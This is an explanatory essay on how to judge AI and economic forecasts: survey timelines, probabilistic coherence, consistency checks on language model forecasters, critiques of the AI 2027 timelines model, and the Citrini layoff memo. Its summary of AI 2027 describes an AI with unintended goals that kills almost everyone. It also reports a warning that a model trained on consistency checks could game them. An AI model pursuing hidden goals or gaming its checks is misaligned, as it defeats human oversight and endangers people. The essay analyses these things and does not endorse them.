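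Respondents do not seem to hold these forecasts firmly. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 in the previous survey to 2116. Tom Adamczewski, in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. In the pooled result, the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Pooling avoids choosing between the two questions, but it does not remove the contradiction between their answers, and Adamczewski was only moderately confident that it was an improvement.

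The 2023 survey is still the latest published round. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covered its later publication in a journal and can be mistaken for a report on a new survey. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but the AI Impacts blog had not listed them by January 2026.

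## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Karger and colleagues excluded some answers they had flagged as incoherent. Excluding such answers makes a survey more accurate only if incoherent answers also tend to be less accurate. Nobody can test that on forecasts for 2030 yet, so the evidence comes from questions with known answers.

### Three bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster gives three probabilities for the US unemployment rate in December 2030: 50 percent that it is below 5 percent, 30 percent that it is at least 5 percent but below 8 percent, and 70 percent that it is below 8 percent. The first two outcomes exclude each other and together make up the third, so the third probability should be 80 percent.

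A bookmaker trades tickets that pay 1 dollar if an event happens, and the forecaster accepts any price that matches their stated probability. The bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket on "below 5" for 50 cents and one on "5 to 8" for 30 cents, then buys a ticket on "below 8" from the forecaster for 70 cents. The forecaster has spent 10 cents more than they received.

| Unemployment rate | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Final result |
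|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 5% to below 8% | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 8% or more | nothing | nothing | −10 cents |

A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. If the forecaster had put "below 8" at 90 percent, the bookmaker would have made the same 10 cents by reversing all three trades.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) defines coherence without mentioning bets, calling a list of forecasts coherent if a single probability distribution could produce every number on it. No distribution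 produces 50, 30 and 70 here.

### What the bets show about belief

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this reasoning to argue that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theorem alone does not establish this conclusion. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker who notices the mistake. A careless bookmaker could also take the wrong side of all three trades and guarantee the forecaster a profit.

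Accepting each bet separately also doesn't commit anyone to accepting them all. A person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar bets but not both. Breaking the rules of probability can be reasonable too. Under those rules, a mathematical theorem has a probability of 100 percent, but someone who has never seen a proof has good reason to doubt it.

A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If the forecaster uses their probabilities to value bets, they will judge each of the three bets fair, even though taking all three guarantees a loss. Their valuations are therefore faulty even if nobody bets.

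### A guaranteed but small gain in accuracy

De Finetti also proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total Brier score whatever happens. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

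The coherent set closest to 50, 30 and 70 percent is 46.7, 26.7 and 73.3 percent. Using it lowers the forecaster's total score for the three questions from 0.430 to 0.427 if unemployment ends below 5 percent, and from 0.830 to 0.827 in the other two cases. The improvement is 0.0033 in every case because it depends only on how far the original numbers were from the coherent ones. With a gap of 40 points instead of 10, the improvement would be 16 times as large, or about 0.053, which is still modest.

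The guarantee applies only to the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. If unemployment ends below 5 percent, the adjusted 46.7 percent is a worse forecast of that event than the original 50 percent.

### Ten checks on language models

Developers would have to wait years to score a language model's forecasts for 2030. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistency could serve as an early sign of accuracy. The study used questions from two forecasting websites and others generated from news articles, all with answers known by the time of the study.

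A language model then turned these into sets of related questions, along with a third batch about events up to 2028 whose outcomes nobody knew yet. One set from the third batch covers whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. Further model calls rated how relevant the questions were to each other and rejected sets with the wrong logical structure. The forecasting model answered each question separately.

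Ten checks compared the answers. Some test simple rules, such as the conjunction rule or the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. In the conditional check, the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both. A second conditional check applies the same rule to three events, as an author must for a scenario with several steps.

Paleka and colleagues measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. A bookmaker who never changed prices could lose without limit, so they assumed one who adjusts the price as the trader buys. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

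profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p and q are both 0.5, the profit is zero. At 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failing. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. The profit is larger because 0.89 implies an 11 percent chance of the other outcome, which is very different odds from 1 percent.

By this standard o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 percent of the checks on opposites for the website questions. The table shows the correlation between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that more consistent models were always more accurate, in exact proportion. The last row uses the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, instead of inconsistency.

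| What is compared with the Brier score | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional check, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may exist because stronger models are better in general, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditional checks predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did on both sets of questions. But the sample was only 15 forecasters built from eight models, and the analysis left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50 percent.

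### Forcing a model to be consistent

If inconsistency causes errors, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. For each question, their program also asked the model a related question and treated the two answers as market prices. It then calculated the consistent prices that a trader would push them towards, and used the new price for the original question as the forecast. For example, if the model answered 70 and 40 percent to two wordings of the same question, the program would give 55.5 percent. They repeated the adjustment up to four times.

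| Rule enforced four times | Failures on that rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.185 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 43% → 9% | 0.201 |
| Two wordings get the same answer | 27% → 3% | 0.175 |
| Both of these | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 27% → 20% | 0.173 |

Two of the four versions became less accurate, and the two improvements were small. Enforcing the rule about opposites also raised the failure rate on the "P and Q" check from 20 to 65 percent. De Finetti's guarantee still holds, because it concerns the total score for all the related questions, while the experiment scored only the original one. Averaging answers to two wordings tends to cancel random errors, which may explain why that version improved. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any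 better.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar looked for every possible Dutch book in a fixed set of questions. They divided a stock's return on the next trading day into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range", excluding the impossible and certain events. For each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), they asked about each event in a separate session.

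In one case, the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 percent but gave the combined range 81.67 percent. This is 3.34 points more than the sum of the two, the same kind of error as in the unemployment example. Spreading a 1 dollar stake equally over the three bets guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents.

For their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 percent of the money staked. It was at least 0.1 percent on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.5 percent on 15 and at least 1 percent on 6. A profit of 0.2 percent means that moving each probability by at most 0.2 percentage points would make the whole set coherent.

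Among 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 percent for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' order by coherence nearly matched their order by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The match between coherence and accuracy may be weaker on questions where knowledge matters more. If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often each range comes up would average a score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' scores. So there was little to know about these stocks beyond the usual frequencies, and a model could lose accuracy mainly by giving badly judged or inconsistent numbers. Some of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, so they may have seen the outcomes. A model that had memorized every outcome would be both accurate and perfectly coherent.

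Putting all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The method also works for outcomes nobody knows yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 percent, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

### Intelligence analysts and students

Adjusting people's answers to make them coherent can greatly reduce their error. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts had each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues. Their probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 154 percent among analysts free to use any method and 177 percent among those trained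 in a standard technique for comparing hypotheses.

The researchers moved each analyst's answers to the nearest coherent set. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error, measured against probabilities calculated with Bayes' theorem, from 23 points to 15, or by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original.

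The same adjustment also reduced the average error of random numbers from 33 points to 21, or by 36 percent. Most of the benefit for individual analysts therefore came from scaling down totals that were far too high, which requires no knowledge of the case. An average that gave more weight to the more coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than a plain average.

Weighting worked better on factual questions. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported improvements of up to 30 percent over a plain average when they both adjusted and weighted the forecasts. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the 2013 study's data from 58 students with a different measure of error and found that weighting alone reduced error by up to 21.4 percent. The two figures are not independent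 evidence because the second comes from the first study's data.

The students had rated related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Giving more weight to coherent answers helped most when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Guessers have to remember their earlier guesses to stay coherent, and people who know the answer don't, so coherence suggested that a student knew that particular answer. Weights based on a student's coherence on other questions helped little or not at all.

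General skill with probability may still matter for accuracy. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, tested how well people understood the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores forecast more accurately, and the test predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure in the study. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found no consistent link, but Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one.

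### Coherent and badly wrong

A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent and still be far from the truth. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that unemployment will be below 5 percent, a 5 percent chance that it will be at least 5 but below 8 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it will be below 8 percent. These probabilities are coherent, and they imply a 90 percent chance of unemployment at 8 percent or more. If unemployment ends below 5 percent, this forecaster's total Brier score is 1.715, about four times as bad as the incoherent forecaster's 0.430.

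People can also be coherent without being accurate. Collins and colleagues describe students who respond to every statement with 50 percent, and others who are certain of something false. A student who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon gives 0 percent to Armstrong, 100 percent to Aldrin and 100 percent to "one or the other". These answers are consistent, so weighting by coherence increases the student's influence on the average. The student who always answers 50 percent would fail the conditional check, which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.

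Coherence checks cannot catch an error that leaves the answers consistent with one another. *Probability Contracts* (2026), a benchmark for language models, therefore separately measures how much a model's answers to equivalent requests disagree and how much error they share. It can separate the two because its problems have exact answers. If a model answers 80 percent to every version of a question whose right answer is 30 percent, its answers have no disagreement but a shared error of 50 percentage points.

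The economists' growth forecasts could contain an error of this kind. Their overall forecast matched the weighted average of their forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, but those three forecasts all assume that firms adopt new technology slowly. If faster adoption adds one percentage point to growth in every scenario, all four forecasts will be one point too low, and the overall forecast will still match the average.

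## AI 2027 and the model behind its dates

Karger and colleagues collected economists' forecasts through a questionnaire, so a tester can only compare the answers with one another. AI 2027, a forecast of much faster AI progress, came with a simulation and its code, so outsiders could check the code against the written method, and both against the forecasters' own estimates.

### The story and its year

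Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how AI might develop up to 2030. In the scenario, AI helps a fictional company, OpenBrain, improve its software 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as people could alone. By early 2027 AI does nearly all the coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and within about a year it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

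The AI no longer has the goals its makers intended, and an employee leaks the warning signs to the press. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the group thought more likely, they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control.

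The group set the story's breakthrough in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's median for the first big milestone was 2030. They kept 2027 because moving the story would have taken a lot of rewriting and because they still considered it the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, if 2027 has a 20 percent chance, earlier years have 10 percent in total, and the other 70 percent is spread thinly over many later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the breakthrough will more likely than not come later.

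In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that a scenario written by picking the most likely event at each step will have too few surprises. Suppose a wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. In any given month it most likely won't happen, so the writer never includes one. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few such events.

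He also said that the story directly used the forecasts of computing power, while the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the group's reasoning. An error in the simulation therefore weakens the support for the date, but the story would have been much the same without the simulation.

### From task lengths to a date

The timelines model estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It relied on time horizons, which the research group METR measures by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI. An 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes means the AI succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. In METR's data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

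The first of the model's two methods extended this trend to the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland estimated at ten years of work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. The second method, which they preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. It followed the time horizon trend from there to a lower threshold, then added estimated delays for the remaining gaps, such as handling more complex code. Both methods then shortened the forecast time to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

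The original model gave a 45 percent chance to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to doublings that get shorter, and 10 percent to doublings that get longer. In the faster curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T, and the first n doublings together take:

total time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. The middle estimate of T was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and a curve that starts in April 2025 becomes infinite in January 2029.

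The table shows that the starting point matters little on this curve. It assumes 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon at the start | Horizon needed | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
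| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

A computational physicist who writes as titotal drew attention to this in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had already run the full simulation with an input of 15 nanoseconds, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, answers this objection well. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get shorter as AI improves, a much weaker AI must have much longer ones. With that adjustment, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. The absurd result came from lowering the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling.

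The limit still depends heavily on the 10 percent. At 5 percent the curve would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15 percent after 30. The original model allowed a range of values for T but fixed this percentage at 10. A sensitivity test like Keepin's would have shown that it was one of the most important numbers in the model. Lifland gave the percentage a range in a revision he put online in June 2025.

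### The case for the faster curve

The write-up had offered several reasons to expect shorter doubling times. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the group withdrew the argument. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which both sides came to regard as weak evidence because it covers few models and may reflect a one-time gain from new training methods.

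A third reason was that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length requires fewer new skills. Someone who can plan a 100-year project and correct its mistakes already has most of the skills for a 500-year project, while a five-minute task may need knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't. titotal doubted that this applies to AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

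The group put most weight on the last argument. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the trend must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever built. METR's researchers had made the same argument. It is sound if we accept that definition of length, but it doesn't show when the trend would speed up or by how much.

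Lifland tested the 10 percent against his own intuition. Without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, he estimated how much harder it is to get from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and then compared weeks with years. His answers implied that doublings shorten by about 7 percent in the first range and 30 percent in the second. By these estimates, the curve rose too fast at short horizons and too slowly at long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

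The data available in 2025 could not settle the question. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well, and one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Even the two curves in the table above would be hard to tell apart for some time. After 15 months, the constant doublings give a horizon of 2.5 hours and the faster ones give 3.6 hours, and measurement error could easily hide that gap.

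People can therefore disagree about how much weight to give the faster curve without contradicting themselves, and the weight they choose strongly affects the date. With middle values for everything else, the first method gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the faster curve and in September 2028 on the constant one.

### Errors within the model

titotal also found errors that don't depend on any view about the future of AI. The most important concerned AI's help with research. The model multiplied the pace of progress by a factor that rose from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 with superhuman coders. titotal extended the formula back to 2022 and got a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. But in the model's write-up, Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024.

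The cause was a coding mistake. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program set the factor to the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That mean is 0.87, so the factor should have been 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median date by nine months.

The second method also differed from its description. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human. titotal did not find that calculation in the code, where each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates. The fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The group replied that the write-up had listed these adjusted dates, which titotal had at first missed. The group then reworded the text to say clearly that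 the forecasters had used their judgement.

The method was also internally inconsistent. The forecasters assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months when AI matched the best human on RE-Bench. They used the same three months to estimate a later delay, although the horizon would have doubled about eight more times by then and, on the faster curve, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.3 months. They accepted that they had combined the parts badly.

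A graph on the AI 2027 website, which Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander also shared elsewhere, did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, while the model used 10 percent. Months later the group found that the code for the graph had applied the 15 percent to the wrong quantity, so the curve did not match the caption. Lifland had planned to replace the graph with a run of the model but ran out of time.

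The group apologised and published a corrected graph. It also pointed out that the faulty curve had been higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so new AI systems that matched the curve were doing better than in that run, and the group had understated its case. This is a fair point about the evidence, but readers had no way to know that the graph and the model were separate.

### Reply, bounty and outside views

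The AI Futures Project had promised to pay people who found mistakes, and it paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Correcting the problems they raised, and a few the group found itself, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

The group still rejected titotal's main conclusion that nobody should base decisions on such a model. People have to make choices that depend on AI's future, such as whether to start law school, and the group argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. titotal preferred plans that would work under very different futures. The group agreed, but added that one of those futures is superhuman AI within a few years. It also said it should have given the faster curve more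 than 45 percent.

Outside reactions were also mixed. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked titotal for writing a detailed critique with the working shown and for giving the forecasters a chance to respond. In the forum post *The practical value of flawed models*, someone who had already tried the code and set the chance of the faster curve to about zero still thought imperfect models could be useful.

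### When AI research speeds itself up

A second model covered the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The group divided the takeoff into milestones and estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next. It then shortened each step according to how much AI would speed up the work.

Whether progress accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does research faster, but each improvement takes more research than the last because the easy ideas run out. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let r be the number of times its research speed doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

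- If r is 2, doubling the total makes research four times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes half as long.
- If r is 1, research is twice as fast and the next doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 0.5, research is only 1.4 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

AI research therefore accelerates on its own only if r is greater than 1. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. As with the time horizon curve, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.3 times the length of the first, although real progress would reach some limit. The group derived r from its own guess of how long human researchers would need for the first step, so r added no independent evidence.

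Research also needs chips for running experiments. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments, AI that codes ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could not do better than double the speed. (How far faster AI research would speed up the rest of the economy is a separate question.)

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier models in December 2025 and includes this limit. In the model, once AI has automated coding, further progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it helps even when chips are scarce. Taste alone can produce an accelerating takeoff if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

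With Lifland's middle estimates, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027. The new model also lets the supply of chips grow, so AI can still reach superintelligence even if doublings don't get shorter, though usually more slowly.

The chance of AI 2027's whole path is higher than multiplying these figures would suggest, because the steps are not independent. If coding turns out to be easy to automate, the rest of research probably is too. Doublings shorten faster than in AI 2027 in 35 percent of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

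### A five-year shift

With middle values for every input, the old time horizon method gave January 2027 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder on the faster curve. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of time horizon growth | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
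| Slower growth in chips and research staff | 1 year |
| Including the chips needed for experiments | 1 year |

About two of the five years came from new estimates of the inputs, and the other three from changes to how the model worked. The two years include the effects of the coding mistake with the speed-up factor and of an assumption the group had made without noticing. The old timelines model treated software improvements as if they never got harder to find, so an AI that doubled research speed would double the rate of progress indefinitely. The takeoff model from the same month allowed for diminishing returns through r, so the two halves of the forecast were inconsistent on this point.

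The announcement of the new model contained a smaller inconsistency. Kokotajlo wrote on 30 December 2025 that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to move his forecast earlier within one to three months, but he left his median unchanged. By the law of total probability, the probability a forecaster assigns today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to assign later. A forecaster who expects to raise the probability of AI by 2029 should therefore raise it now. A median can drift a little without breaking this rule, but the announcement did not include that explanation.

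In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone, slightly weaker than a superhuman coder, is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the group considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, because there was no agreement on what horizon an automated coder needs or how fast the trend should bend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up programmers.

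The speed-up calculation starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The starting point matters here, unlike on the faster curve. If programmers were only 4 percent faster, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo found plausible, the calculation would give 2030.

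All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people had estimated the inputs for all three measures. They acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at a simplified speed-up forecast before choosing his numbers.

In the August update, the group also decided that all its dates would assume no deliberate slowdown. Until then, some members had been forecasting what would happen if companies moved as fast as technically possible, while the published notes implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other delays. It makes little sense to compare or average forecasts that assume such different conditions.

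### The scenario's dates and what happened

Kokotajlo's group has graded its own scenario twice. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and that most of the other predictions were on time. In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace were 75 percent.

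The scenario called its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation", which fits what happened. It predicted that in the middle of the year China's government would merge the country's AI projects and put most of its effort into getting chips, but there was no sign of this by August. It put the gap between Chinese and American models at about six months, close to the seven months the group measured. In the story, OpenBrain's security could by then keep out major criminal hackers. The group doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the same rating, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, but it thought they might do better on protecting their models from theft. The scenario's largest error was in predicting a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI.

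The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also did badly at first. AI Futures Project (2026) explained that its figure for early 2025 was too high because it was set before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Starting from too high a figure made later progress look slower than it was. Forecasters outside the group mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only a little.

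The comparison changed in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Every member of the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given a 50 percent chance of reaching that point before 2029.

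METR said that the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI's share were the same, AI alone would be making progress about 1.2 times as fast, less than the scenario had for early 2026. METR published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the conclusion. The coding mistake that titotal found in 2025 had changed the forecast by nine months, and an error of that size could move a mid-2027 forecast into 2028.

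## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis memo

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the AI layoff scenario most widely discussed in early 2026, came without a model, unlike AI 2027. But it gives figures for wages, investment, output and unemployment. National accounting links these quantities, so a tester can check whether the figures are consistent with one another.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (Citrini Research, 2026) is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026, based on an idea by the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The firm's founder, James Van Geelen, spent 100 hours on it, according to Fortune (2026). Citrini Research called it a scenario, not a prediction, and was certain that parts of it would not come true.

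### Layoffs that pay for more AI

In the memo, AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025. Companies can write their own software, or threaten to, so software vendors have to cut prices. The vendors lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, and soon every company with many office workers does the same. A typical firm's annual spending on employees falls from 100 million dollars to 70 million, while its spending on AI rises from 5 million to 20 million.

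Meanwhile, consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that act as middlemen. Laid-off office workers take worse jobs and push down wages there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have jobs save more because they fear they are next. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

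Share prices rise until October 2026, but by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession. Loans to software companies default, and markets crash that November. In June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak. The labour share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. The memo calls the underlying problem "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

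### The fall in share prices

Many software and finance shares fell after the memo came out, including several it named, as Noah Smith noted in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. How much of the fall the memo caused is unclear. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* mentions IBM's shares dropping about 13 percent that day, but Smith attributes this to news that Anthropic's models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the memo may have partly caused the week's dip.

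The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, said he did not know whether the memo had moved the market. He recalled that during the 1987 crash the economist Robert Shiller asked investors why they were selling, and the only consistent answer was that prices were falling. Even if the memo had clearly caused a crash, that would show only that investors found it frightening.

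### Following the money

National accountants can measure GDP by adding up spending on new goods and services or by adding up the income people and companies earn from producing them. The two totals must match because one party's spending is another's income. Firms pay wages and dividends to households, and households spend the money at firms, which economists call the circular flow of income.

The economists Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie built models that record every payment in a table. Each row is a kind of payment, and each column is a group that pays or receives it. Each row adds up to zero because whatever one group pays, another receives. The bottom row shows what each group has left over, and it also adds up to zero because nobody can lend unless somebody borrows. These models are called stock-flow consistent because each group's yearly saving or borrowing must match the change in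 its stock of wealth or debt.

The table applies this method to the memo's story in an invented country with a GDP of 100. Plus signs mark money received, and arrows show the change after the layoffs. Wages fall from 56 to 46, as the labour share does in the memo, and firms spend half of the savings on AI, as the memo's typical firm does. Households pay 2 less in tax and spend 8 less. AI suppliers spend all their revenue on data centres, which they buy from other firms.

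| Payment | Households | Firms | AI suppliers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +56 → +46 | −56 → −46 | | |
| Dividends | +39 | −39 | | |
| Taxes | −20 → −18 | | | +20 → +18 |
| Consumer spending | −75 → −67 | +75 → +67 | | |
| Government purchases | | +20 | | −20 |
| AI services | | −5 → −10 | +5 → +10 | |
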